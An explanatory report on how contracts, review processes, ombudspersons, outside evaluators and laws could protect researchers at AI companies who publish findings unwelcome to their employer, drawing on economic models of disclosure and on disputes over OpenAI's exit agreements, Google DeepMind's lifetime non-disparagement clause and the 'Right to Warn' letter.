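# Safeguards for research independence inside AI developers

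## What the safeguards are and how to tell whether one works

Some researchers at AI companies study how their employer's products affect users. Sometimes their findings conflict with the company's products, plans or public statements. Such work is dissenting research, and the employer can usually keep it private. Safeguards for research independence are the contract terms, offices, team structures and laws that would limit that power.

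When a company keeps a finding to itself, outsiders can seldom discover it on their own. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that technology companies control the data needed to study their products, and that their large internal research teams are not obliged to share results. They compare this to a situation in which only oil and gas companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate, and had convincing legal grounds for keeping it private.

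### Why the company decides by default

Under US copyright law, the employer is the author of whatever an employee writes as part of the job, and owns it unless a written agreement provides otherwise. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, sets out this rule in its guidance on jury instructions. A paper that a researcher writes at work therefore normally belongs to the company. Copyright covers only the wording, so a researcher who resigned could in principle describe the same result in new sentences, but confidentiality agreements prevent this.

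Such agreements are broad and common. A model policy from SHRM, the professional association for human-resources managers, requires employees to keep a company's confidential information secret and use it only in the company's interest. Courts enforce terms like these. xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, sued a former engineer for breaching an agreement on confidential information and inventions and for misappropriating trade secrets (*Complaint*, 2025). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ordered the engineer to comply with the agreement and temporarily barred the engineer from any role in generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor. The case concerned an alleged theft of secrets, so it is a poor guide to how a judge would treat a safety paper, but the breadth of the order still gives researchers reason to hesitate before publishing without permission.

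Besides rules on ownership and confidentiality, researchers face pre-publication review, in which the company checks a paper before its staff may submit or release it. Reviews have become stricter at some of the largest laboratories. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report, based on seven current and former scientists, that Google DeepMind had introduced tighter vetting and more bureaucracy. At Meta, two people told Huang and Weinberg, in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*, that the company's fundamental research lab, FAIR, would have to pass an additional review before publishing. heise online's *FAIR* relayed a Meta spokesperson's reply that the company had not prevented researchers from publishing. Both accounts can be true, because a review can delay a paper or wear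 out its authors without anyone forbidding publication.

### Good reasons, and the reason in dispute

Most parties accept four grounds for holding a paper back: it may expose users' private data, help an attacker, give away a trade secret, or be wrong. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage thought some publishing constraints reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy, but the constraints had "become too much" for him. Some proposals would also have the state review papers for security risks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research (2026)* proposes that high-risk organisations submit results to a verification authority before publication. It cites the American precedents of the Atomic Energy Act, which classifies nuclear-weapons design information by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government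 forbid publication of certain patent applications.

The disputed reason for withholding a paper is that its findings would hurt the business. Companies rarely give this reason, but the Financial Times' sources at DeepMind described something close to it. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, which summarised their testimony, management held some papers for up to six months and refused others. The refused papers included ones with sensitive information about Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and comparisons with competitors that made Gemini look bad. Refusing an unfavourable comparison is a commercial decision rather than protection of a trade secret, even if the same reviewer makes both kinds of refusal.

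Legal risk falls between the two. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks (2025)* notes that a record showing a company knew of a potential harm and failed to respond may help establish negligence in court. A lawyer who advises against recording such a finding is doing the job properly, but the effect on the public is the same as if the sales department had asked for it to be left out.

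An accepted reason for changing a paper can easily hide a disputed one, such as protecting sales, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a company sells a homework tutor built on its chatbot, and two of its researchers compare the exam results of 6,000 pupils. Pupils who used the tutor every day did worse in exams taken without it than similar pupils who rarely used it. The gap was widest at age twelve, and the company is preparing to sell the tutor to middle schools. During review, a privacy lawyer asks the researchers to drop the breakdown by age because some groups are small enough to identify a child. The product team objects that the description of when the tutor reveals an answer is a trade secret. A security reviewer removes the prompts that made the tutor give full solutions. A senior scientist correctly points out that heavy users may have been struggling beforehand, and requests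 a further analysis that will take six months. Nobody mentions sales, but the published paper reports only that results vary with usage, and it comes out after the schools have signed.

All of those objections could be sincere. One check is whether a smaller change would resolve them. The researchers could merge the small groups instead of dropping age altogether, or publish now and state the limitation. The other check is whether the same people would have objected if the tutor had raised scores, since the children would have been just as identifiable and the mechanism just as secret. Outsiders can't make the second check from a single paper, because they also need a record of how reviewers treated papers with favorable results.

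Bak-Coleman and colleagues recount that four Meta staff members gave the US Congress internal documents and alleged that the company had deleted and edited evidence of risks to children on its apps and virtual-reality devices. Meta answered that any such deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. Disputes over what to disclose also arise where everyone has promised openness. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites a person who knew of past dealings with AI companies, who said that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reader needs to judge a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

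### Five families of safeguard

Proposals differ mostly in whom they trust with the final say over a paper's content and whether it is published. Five questions show how they differ. The answers below describe the usual form of each family of proposals, but individual schemes vary.

| Safeguard | Who can trigger it? | Who decides? | By what deadline? | With what remedy? | Who can repeal it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
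| Publication right | The researcher, by submitting a paper | The company, on listed grounds only; a court or arbitrator if they disagree | A fixed number of days | Permission to publish, or damages | Both parties if it is in a contract; the company alone if it is in a policy |
| Ombudsperson or adjudicator | A researcher with a complaint | An ombudsperson advises; an adjudicator rules | Whatever the office's charter sets | Mediation, a recommendation or a binding ruling | Usually the company |
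| Separate team | The head of the team | The head of the team, or a board committee | Often none | Release through the team's own route | Senior management |
| Outside researchers under contract | The outside body | Whoever has the final say under the agreement | The agreed review period | Publication, or a public statement about cuts | Either side, when the agreement ends |
| Legal mandate | A worker, a regulator or both | A regulator or court | Set by statute, though litigation can take years | Orders, fines, compensation | The legislature |

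A publication right is a researcher's enforceable entitlement to publish, which the company may delay or redact only on listed grounds. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring (2026)* includes a clause of this kind, written for outside researchers who worked with a company's data. The lead researcher must show the company any proposed publication thirty days ahead. In that time the company may require the deletion of confidential information, and may ask for up to thirty more days to file patents. If the findings are negative, it may begin to fix the problem and have the paper record its efforts. But the company must allow enough disclosure for "complete and accurate publication" of the results. Under such a clause, the tutor paper might lose a paragraph to the trade-secret objection, but the request for six months' further analysis would not entitle the company to delay publication. Somebody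 would still need to rule on how much disclosure is enough.

An ombudsperson is a neutral person who hears complaints and can advise or mediate but usually cannot compel anyone to act. An independent adjudicator is someone outside the company's chain of command who decides disputes over papers, and those decisions may be advisory or binding. Either way, the researcher has to show the paper to somebody, and a confidentiality agreement may make that risky. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* notes that employees may fear that talking to outside reviewers is a breach of contract. It recommends that management spell out what the agreements cover and offer anonymous channels. An adjudicator is of little use if researchers are afraid to approach them, so the safeguard should include an explicit exception to the confidentiality terms.

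A separate team is an ethics or safety group with its own reporting line, budget or publication route, which product managers don't control. Its researchers therefore don't have to fight over each paper. Its weak point, listed in the last column of the table, is that the company can dissolve the team. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes a recurring pattern in which employees speak out and the company responds by "reorganizing the team out of existence", while announcing that the work is now everyone's responsibility. Companies often reorganise for other reasons, so motive is hard to prove.

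Outside researchers do not depend directly on the company for their salaries. Some are now embedded assessors, who work inside an AI company but are employed by an outside body. The company may still provide the money. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Companies also differ in how much control they keep over what evaluators publish. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic keeps a right to sign off reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI says it removes secret details and lets reviewers disclose when the cuts were large, a modest remedy that at least tells readers something is missing.

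A legal mandate is a duty or right set by law and enforceable by a regulator or court. A company cannot repeal it, but it can withdraw its own policy at will and leave a publication right out of the next contract it offers. A mandate protects only the people the law covers. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for instance, supports independent researchers' requests for platform data but does not help an employee whose paper is stuck in review. Laws can also restrict what researchers disclose, as the secrecy statutes do.

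### When a safeguard has held up

A safeguard has held up if someone invoked it in a real dispute, against the institution's interest, and it produced the outcome it promised. Four questions settle the matter:

1. Did someone invoke the safeguard against a commercial interest?
2. Did the finding appear unaltered?
3. Did the researcher keep the job?
4. Did the safeguard survive the dispute?

The opening question excludes easy cases. Publishing a hundred flattering papers on time does not test a review policy. Brundage's departure is a borderline case. He wrote that it was hard to publish on every topic he cared about because OpenAI was so prominent and reviewed its output from so many angles. He did not describe a dispute over a particular paper or an attempt to use a safeguard, so his account is good evidence that review was a burden but does not show whether a safeguard works.

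A paper is "unaltered" if it keeps its claim and the evidence a reader needs to judge it. Reviewers can still make changes that preserve these, or every corrected error would count as a failure. The tutor paper would pass if its smallest age groups were merged, but not if its result were softened to "varies with usage". The safeguard also fails if a decision was promised in thirty days and the paper appeared a year later, after the sale it might have affected.

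The last two questions are about whether the safeguard will work for the next paper. If a finding is published intact and its author then loses their job, the safeguard has protected the finding, but colleagues will probably be less willing to use it. An embedded assessor could similarly lose access or be denied a contract renewal. Whether the safeguard survives also takes time to judge, because a company can honour a publication right in March and rewrite the policy in September.

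### Why the known cases are not a fair sample

The test can only be applied to known cases, and some cases are harder to discover than others. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that burying internal research is perhaps the "least detectable" way an industry delays the gathering of evidence. Some studies never begin. The Meta staff members also reported that company lawyers had advised researchers against collecting sensitive data, including data on children using virtual-reality devices. Other papers are never written because researchers expect trouble. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish on the risks of artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most intellectual work. This is his impression, and there is no record of unwritten papers to check it against.

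Disputes can end without a public record. A settlement may include a non-disparagement clause, which forbids the worker to criticise the employer. Arbitration, a private substitute for court, leaves little for outsiders to read. OpenAI uses it, with listed exceptions, for disputes with job applicants.

The disputes that become public tend to involve people with unusual standing. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, found that elite researchers were heading the open revolt in the leading companies. Such people can expect other job offers, unlike a junior employee on a work visa. The best-known disputes also ended badly. Examples include Timnit Gebru's exit from Google after a dispute over a paper (Kahn, 2020, *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*) and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI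 fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

The known cases are not enough to conclude that safeguards nearly always fail, because successes can go unseen. Suppose two companies each block forty papers in a year for business reasons. At the first, an ombudsperson quietly gets thirty of those decisions reversed, and two of the ten papers that stay blocked leak. At the second, the ombudsperson gets none reversed, and two papers also leak. Outsiders would see two failures at each company, even though the first company's safeguard worked three times out of four. Bak-Coleman and colleagues infer from leaks at technology companies that a much larger volume of suppressed research probably exists. The inference is reasonable, but leaks alone cannot establish how much larger that volume is or how often a safeguard prevented suppression.

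Counting the papers companies publish is of limited help in detecting whether they suppress research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research (2025)* examined 1,527 papers on generative AI from company laboratories between 2020 and March 2025, and found that most of the research on testing and evaluation concerned models before their release. The scarcity of work on what happens after release might reflect suppression or, equally, what the researchers found interesting. Individual papers are also hard to interpret. Facebook employees once reported a substantial fall in hate speech after an intervention on the platform, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no published Facebook study of an intervention that had failed. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the company succeeded on its first attempt or had earlier failures that it did not publish.

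The number of studies that a company began is missing, and without it nobody can calculate the share that goes unpublished. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that journals require independent ethical approval for all research on human subjects, perhaps along with registration of each study, which would give some idea of that share. The requirement would affect only work that a company might want to publish, so an internal analysis of user logs that was never meant for a journal would not be registered.

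## Theory: why a company would bind itself, and when it would break the promise

A company that promises to let its researchers publish gives up some control over what the public learns about its products. Economists have studied two benefits it may get in return: researchers may accept lower pay, and readers may put more trust in the company's favourable findings. Both benefits depend on people believing the promise, so the company has a reason to keep it, but only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

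### What researchers pay for the freedom to publish

Comparing salaries across companies doesn't reliably show how much pay researchers will give up for the right to publish, because companies that allow publication tend to hire abler scientists, who earn more anywhere. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 1999) avoids this problem by comparing several job offers made to the same person. If a biologist could earn $80,000 at a company that forbids publication and $60,000 at one that allows it, the biologist's talent cannot explain the difference.

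Stern surveyed 107 biologists with doctorates who were looking for permanent jobs in 1998 and 1999 and had 223 offers among them. Excluding jobs without research and people with a single offer left 66 people with 166 offers. Across the whole group, salary had almost no relation to permission to publish, but among the offers each person received, the jobs that allowed publication paid about 25 to 27 percent less. That figure is a net effect. Researchers who take part in open science hear of discoveries earlier, so companies may also gain when their staff publish, and some of that gain could raise salaries.

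More than 90 percent of the offers allowed publication, so the estimate depends on the few people who also had an offer that did not. When Stern left out university jobs, the discount shrank and became only marginally significant. In *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Williams (2015) gives a discount of about 20 percent for the 2004 version of the study. Williams also points out that the biologists may have wanted publications to show to future employers, rather than valuing open science for itself.

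Individual scientists also differ widely from the average. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists what salary they would want from companies that allowed publication and from companies that didn't. Some would have given up publishing for no extra pay, while more capable scientists wanted more money to give it up. A secretive company could therefore staff its laboratory cheaply with people who don't mind secrecy, but it would probably lose some talented scientists.

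Neither study measured how much pay scientists would give up for the freedom to publish findings that hurt their employer. A biologist weighing two offers mostly thinks about ordinary papers. A company that blocked one paper in fifty, always the most damaging one, might still keep nearly all of the discount on pay that scientists accept in return for being allowed to publish.

### When the firm should keep control

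Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, start from Stern's result and ask who should direct research. They treat academic freedom as a transfer of control rights. A university commits itself to letting scientists choose their own approach, while a company keeps the right to choose for them. In their model, a product earns money only if every stage of research succeeds. At each stage, a scientist may prefer either the practical work that advances the product or something else. Scientists dislike having to do the work they don't prefer, by an amount *z*, and ask for higher pay in advance if they expect it.

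Control makes a difference only when the scientist would have chosen the other work. In those cases, the firm's expected gain is *s* × *V*, where *s* is the chance of success and *V* is the value of the finished product, and control costs it *z* in higher wages. At the last stage, the firm should keep control when *s* × *V* is greater than *z*. If *z* is $100,000 and the chance of success is 10 percent, control is profitable when the product is worth more than $1 million.

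Success at earlier stages is worth much less, because it only allows an attempt at the next stage. Aghion and colleagues consider a $10 billion drug that needs ten successful stages. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the last nine all succeed, completing the first is worth only about $10 million, and scientists with lower pay and more freedom may be the better choice. The case for leaving control with the firm is strongest when the payoff is large and near.

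Applied to an AI company, this suggests giving researchers freedom in speculative work and directing them more tightly as an AI model approaches release. Tests of a nearly finished product take place when managers have the most to gain from control. *V* in the theoretical model is the product's commercial value and leaves out harm to users, so the theory helps explain why companies tighten control but can't show that the public benefits. It also concerns the choice of research, and offers little guidance on who should decide whether to publish an unwelcome result.

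Aghion and colleagues also doubt that a company can credibly promise freedom. After scientists sign their contracts, a manager can still steer them, for instance by buying equipment that suits only the practical work. In an extension of the model, managers must work to understand a project well enough to overrule the scientist, and they put in more effort as the payoff gets closer. This is consistent with companies such as 3M and Google reportedly giving some employees a day a week for their own research, but it also implies that such freedom shrinks when a project becomes valuable. University administrators can promise freedom more credibly, partly because they do not share in the profits.

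### Why a promise makes good news more believable

Suppose the company with the homework tutor publishes a study in which pupils' scores went up, and readers do not know how many other studies it ran. If a useless tutor has a one-in-twenty chance of appearing to work in any one study, then at least one of ten independent studies will make it look effective about 40 percent of the time. The company could publish that study and withhold the rest. If readers trust a promise to publish all ten, they can see whether the good result was the only one, and a run of good results becomes much more persuasive.

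In some circumstances a company would disclose everything without any promise. *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (Shishkin, 2022) reviews the classic argument for this, which economists call unravelling. Suppose every company has tested its product, can prove the result, and knows that buyers know this. The company with the best result publishes it. Buyers then lower their opinion of the companies that stay silent, so the one with the next best result publishes too. This continues until buyers can infer that a silent company has the worst product.

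Unravelling fails when buyers cannot tell whether a company has a result. A company with a bad result can then pretend that its test was inconclusive or never took place. Shishkin describes an entrepreneur who, before testing a project, might prefer investors to see the full results whatever they are, but who would rather say nothing after learning that the project is poor. A binding promise is useful because it prevents the entrepreneur from acting on this change of mind.

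The option to hide results also affects which tests a company runs. In Shishkin's model, when a test is unlikely to yield usable evidence, the sender chooses a pass/fail test over a more detailed one. The tutor company might likewise test only whether its product meets some standard, and never find out how the effect varies with age.

A company that cannot make a credible promise may have to earn trust by doing extra research. Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, models a biased sender whose research effort readers cannot observe. The sender ends up disclosing all its research, but it has to do more than if readers could watch, and the extra expense leaves it worse off. By this reasoning, a company could gain from a public register of the studies it begins.

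These models mostly assume that readers notice a company's silence and draw the right conclusion. According to *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, even a small share of naively optimistic consumers, who buy as if every product were very safe, weakens the incentive to disclose voluntarily. Parents who do not know about the tutor's missing studies will not hold them against the company.

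### The price at which a promise breaks

An invented example illustrates the size of such incentives. Suppose a reputation for publishing everything is worth $10 million a year to a company. It would save that much on salaries alone if 100 researchers each accepted $100,000 a year less for the freedom to publish. If the company discounts future income at 20 percent a year, a high rate that gives much more weight to money now than later, then $10 million a year forever is worth $10 million ÷ 0.20, or $50 million, today.

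If breaking the promise once destroys the company's whole reputation, it costs the company $50 million. A rational company will therefore publish a finding that would cost it $30 million in lost sales and suppress one that would cost $200 million. The promise fails for the findings that most threaten the business, which will often be the ones users most need to know about, since a serious defect in a popular product is expensive to admit.

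This calculation overstates the strength of the company's promise because it assumes that everyone finds out about the breach. If a buried finding has only a 30 percent chance of coming to light, the expected loss falls to $15 million, and the company will bury the $30 million finding as well. Impatience also weakens the promise. A company that urgently needs to raise money might discount the future at 40 percent, which halves the value of its reputation to $25 million.

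A legal penalty raises the threshold by the fine, *F*, multiplied by the probability of enforcement, *p*. A $1 million fine with a one-in-ten chance of enforcement raises it from $50 million to $50.1 million. For the company to publish the $200 million finding, *p* × *F* would have to reach $150 million, which requires a $1.5 billion fine at the same odds. The maximum fine in an AI statute is therefore a poor guide to its effect unless one also knows how likely a regulator is to impose it.

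A law can achieve more by making concealment harder. If whistleblower protections or compulsory inspections raised the chance of discovery from 30 to 60 percent, the expected loss of reputation would rise by $15 million, 150 times the effect of the $1 million fine.

Court judgments can be far larger than that fine. Olson (2026), in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, reports $42 billion in recent penalties against Meta and notes that AI companies lack legal protections that web platforms had for decades. Even a 1 percent chance of a $10 billion judgment would add $100 million to the expected cost of burying a finding, or about $40 million if the judgment came five years later and the company discounted at 20 percent. But penalties for harming users do not always encourage openness, because a company may conclude that it is safer not to have a damaging study in its files at all.

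The theory implies that there is a threshold, but not where it lies. No study described here measures what a reputation for openness is worth to an AI company, how likely a suppressed finding is to leak, or what a typical unwelcome finding would cost. The reputation might be worth almost nothing if customers ignored research policy, or billions if hospitals and governments bought only from developers they trusted, in which case the promise would hold for nearly every finding. Managers can also ignore the calculation and publish out of conviction, or suppress a paper that merely annoys them.

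### Voluntary safeguards or mandates

A company can adopt a publication policy within weeks, while a legislature may need years and may write definitions that soon go out of date. The company's reviewers can also judge better than a regulator which details would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret. These advantages hold for the many papers that would do the company little harm. When publication would do it serious harm, the reviewers have a conflict of interest because they work for the company.

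The more serious argument for voluntary safeguards is that companies may stop studying harms if they must publish what they find. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a senior Meta data analyst gave a Tennessee jury a version of the company's case, opposing the release of user research because a famous leak had shown how easily people could misinterpret and misrepresent it.

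Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, work out when this objection is right. In their model, a company can pay to learn how risky its product is. If disclosure is voluntary, it publishes good news and hides bad news. Its silence makes buyers only somewhat suspicious, because some silent companies have never done the research. Mandatory disclosure forces the company to publish bad news too, which makes the research less valuable to it, so fewer companies do the research.

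For example, suppose a study costs $1 million and is equally likely to produce good or bad news. Publishing good news raises profit by $4 million, and publishing bad news lowers it by $4 million. Under a mandate, these effects cancel out on average, leaving an expected loss of $1 million, so the company does not run the study. Under voluntary disclosure, the company can publish good news and withhold bad news. Suppose that silence costs it $1 million in lost sales, whether or not it has done any research. The study then brings in an average of $1.5 million before its cost, or $0.5 million after it. The company runs the study because doing nothing would lose $1 million.

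Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either system can be better for society. But the benefit they credit to voluntary disclosure comes from more good news reaching buyers. When one of the extra studies reveals a serious risk, the company keeps the result secret, so this benefit doesn't help anyone who wants dissenting research published. However, their basic model doesn't allow for a company repairing its product after a bad result. If the tutor company privately discovered the harm to twelve-year-olds and fixed it, pupils would benefit even if the study was never published.

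Meta's history offers some support for the worry about lost research. *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (Hughes and Swift, 2026) reports that in September 2021, during intense public criticism of the company, Mark Zuckerberg asked senior managers whether it should stop studying mental health harms to users. *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Vanian, 2026) describes how the company's internal research later counted against it in two trials. The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* extends the concern to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which also study how their models behave. Meta's findings came out through leaks and lawsuits rather than a general duty to publish, but such a duty would create a similar incentive to avoid research that might produce bad news.

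Companies may stop studying harms even when no law requires them to publish the results. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Accused of Concealing Research on Social Media’s Mental Health Impact* reports allegations by US school districts that Meta halted internal research after finding evidence of harm. If the allegations are true, Meta stopped the research even though it could choose whether to disclose the findings.

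Supporters of mandates can answer the objection by proposing that the law require companies to conduct the studies as well as publish them. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be the better system if a government could perfectly regulate what companies test, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. American rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one. An AI regulator could face the same difficulty, since the most important harm may be one that nobody thought to require tests for.

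Another advantage of mandates is that the company cannot repeal them when a finding threatens its profits. The state can also compel testimony and documents, which a private auditor cannot. In Henry's model, from *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, mandatory disclosure can leave society worse off because companies no longer do extra research to prove their honesty. But the paper also identifies cases in which the company withholds evidence, and a mandate is more attractive in those cases.

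The two positions lead to different predictions:

| What to observe | If voluntary safeguards work well | If companies need a mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that would cost the company a lot | It publishes them under its own policy | It publishes cheap findings and buries expensive ones |
| Publication policies as commercial stakes rise | They stay in force | Companies narrow or drop them |
| Researchers' response to new restrictions | Enough of them leave or demand higher pay to make the company reconsider | Too few react, or the company accepts the cost |
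| Studies of harm after a disclosure law | Companies start fewer of them | The number holds up, especially where the law requires the studies |

Both sides could be partly right. A law might bring expensive findings into the open and also discourage companies from starting new studies.

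## What employment contracts and company policies promise

An AI company can change its policies without its researchers' agreement, so a promise to let them publish is safer in a contract. But the contract terms that have become public mostly restrict what researchers can say.

### What a researcher signs

Suppose one of the two researchers who studied the homework tutor resigns to warn schools. The company owns the unpublished paper, and the confidentiality agreement still covers the exam results. If the researcher also agreed to a non-disparagement clause, they can't criticise the tutor even using only information from the company's own website. Such clauses normally cover true statements as well as false ones, so they restrict much more speech than defamation law does.

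Resigning can also limit where a researcher works next. Google DeepMind uses non-compete clauses, which stop people from joining a rival for some time after they leave. Abdullahi explains in *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* that California does not enforce these clauses, while the UK, where DeepMind has its headquarters, allows them if they are "reasonable". A London researcher who quits over a blocked paper may have to wait before doing similar work elsewhere.

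Companies often let researchers share their opinions publicly. Curi describes "largely freewheeling policies" that let elite researchers criticise rivals and comment on the AI race on X. That tolerance does not extend to internal data, and a researcher can need permission to publish even one table of results.

### What the policies offer

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to providing public goods, which at the time included publishing most of its AI research, but it expected safety and security concerns to reduce publication later. This statement of intent sets no deadline and leaves every decision to the company, so a researcher could not use it to get a blocked paper released.

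A company can withdraw even a specific commitment. After employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to use AI in drone operations, Google published a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It quietly removed the pledge from its website in February 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). The law often permits such reversals. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that an employer could end a job-security policy of indefinite duration if it gave reasonable notice and did not interfere with vested benefits.

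Companies also have policies on raising concerns. OpenAI published its own in October 2024, and Google told the Washington Post that its staff can report safety concerns through internal channels. Researchers can use these channels to bring a problem to people who could fix it, but doing so does not get a paper released. A manager can comply with the policy by listening to the researcher, without taking any action.

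Outsiders can't easily tell whether any major AI developer gives its employees a right to publish, because the companies don't normally release their employment contracts. A sought-after scientist may well have negotiated such a right privately. But a private right would do little to make the company's findings more credible, because readers wouldn't know about it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. According to a passage from Piper that Simon Willison posted on his blog, even acknowledging that the agreement existed would breach it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the share in the company they had already earned. For many people this was probably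 worth millions of dollars.

According to *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees*, a forum post that relies on press reports, new OpenAI employees agreed to sign a "general release" on leaving or forfeit their vested units. A general release is usually a promise not to sue over past events. Employees learned only on leaving that OpenAI's version included a lifelong non-disparagement clause.

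The post argues that the clause was unenforceable because contract law generally doesn't allow one side to surprise the other with new terms, or to add them without giving something in return. The argument is plausible, though its author had not seen the contracts. It would also have been little comfort to someone deciding whether to sign. Suppose a departing researcher has $2 million in vested equity, and a lawyer puts the chance of winning in court at 80 percent. Most people would still sign, because refusing means an expected loss of $400,000, plus legal fees and perhaps years of waiting.

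Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI over doubts about the company's responsibility. *Articles about recent OpenAI departures* credits him with refusing to take on further confidentiality obligations.

Within days of Piper's report in May 2024, OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the clause also bound the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already written that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would.

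If Altman's account is right, the clause silenced people even though OpenAI never enforced it. The documents prove that the threat existed, but not how many people kept quiet because of it. The ban on mentioning the agreement helps explain why outsiders took so long to find out. When OpenAI backed down, former employees regained only the freedom to criticise it. They still owed the company confidentiality, so they could call its safety work inadequate but could not publish the internal results that had convinced them.

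### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

Sofia Liguori was a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, on a team that looked for beneficial uses of AI. She objected to the company's contracts with the Israeli government and the Pentagon. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that a senior manager refused her request to discuss the Israeli contract in a team meeting. She officially resigned on 20 October 2026 and criticised Google publicly, although her contract barred her from doing so for life. She had been prepared to lose her job, but told Breese that the risk of "being sued by Google is different".

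Her departure was one of two that month over military work, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026), and it prompted colleagues to check their own contracts, where many found the same clause. The Washington Post reported the dispute on 3 November, after examining a contract and interviewing two employees.

Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), summarising the Post's account, says staff feared that the clause could stop researchers from warning the public about the technology they build, and that the mere possibility of legal action encourages self-censorship. Dozens joined an internal discussion, and some referred to George Orwell's *1984*. Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced* (2026) reports one employee's comment to the Post that outsiders often learn of harms only when staff speak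 up.

In response, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving. Google also removed the post-employment ban from new contracts but left existing ones as they were. The employees want the ban removed from existing contracts too. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, citing the Post, quotes one of them as saying, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people."

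There is good reason to insist on an amended contract rather than rely on a company's assurance. English courts can hold a company to an assurance that someone has relied on, but the company can often withdraw it for the future by giving reasonable notice. Without an amended contract, a former employee who plans to speak in 2030 would have to trust that Google's management had not changed its mind.

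DeepMind's clause may also be harder to challenge in court than OpenAI's was. OpenAI introduced its terms when people left, so they could argue that the terms came as a surprise. Many DeepMind employees accepted the clause when they were hired, in exchange for the job.

The change in Google's new contracts matters less for dissenting research than it seems. Google stopped extending the ban beyond employment, but new hires are apparently still bound by it while they work there, which is when researchers write nearly all their papers. Liguori's dispute was about military contracts rather than a suppressed finding, so it isn't direct evidence of how Google would treat a former employee who disclosed such a finding.

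*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported on 1 December that the company was looking to amend the old contracts retroactively. The article is sympathetic to the staff and includes no confirmation from Google. It also cites Liguori, who concluded from her own research that no other leading AI company has such a restrictive clause.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

Shortly after the OpenAI affair, in June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

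1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. It will give current and former employees an anonymous way to raise concerns about risks with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise these concerns publicly, so long as they protect trade secrets.
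4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Companies have gone furthest on the first. OpenAI had already dropped its exit clause by October 2024, when Anthropic promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. Anthropic made that promise in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Google's assurance to former employees is a more limited commitment of the same kind, and it came more than two years later and under pressure.

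Companies have only partly adopted the second principle. OpenAI has an anonymous hotline, and Anthropic's policy allows anonymous reports of noncompliance with the policy. Both channels are mainly internal, whereas the letter called for one that also reaches regulators and an independent body.

The third depends more on how managers behave than on any document. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns, as Curi reports. Such openness is encouraging, though endorsing a warning in general terms is less risky than publishing the data behind it.

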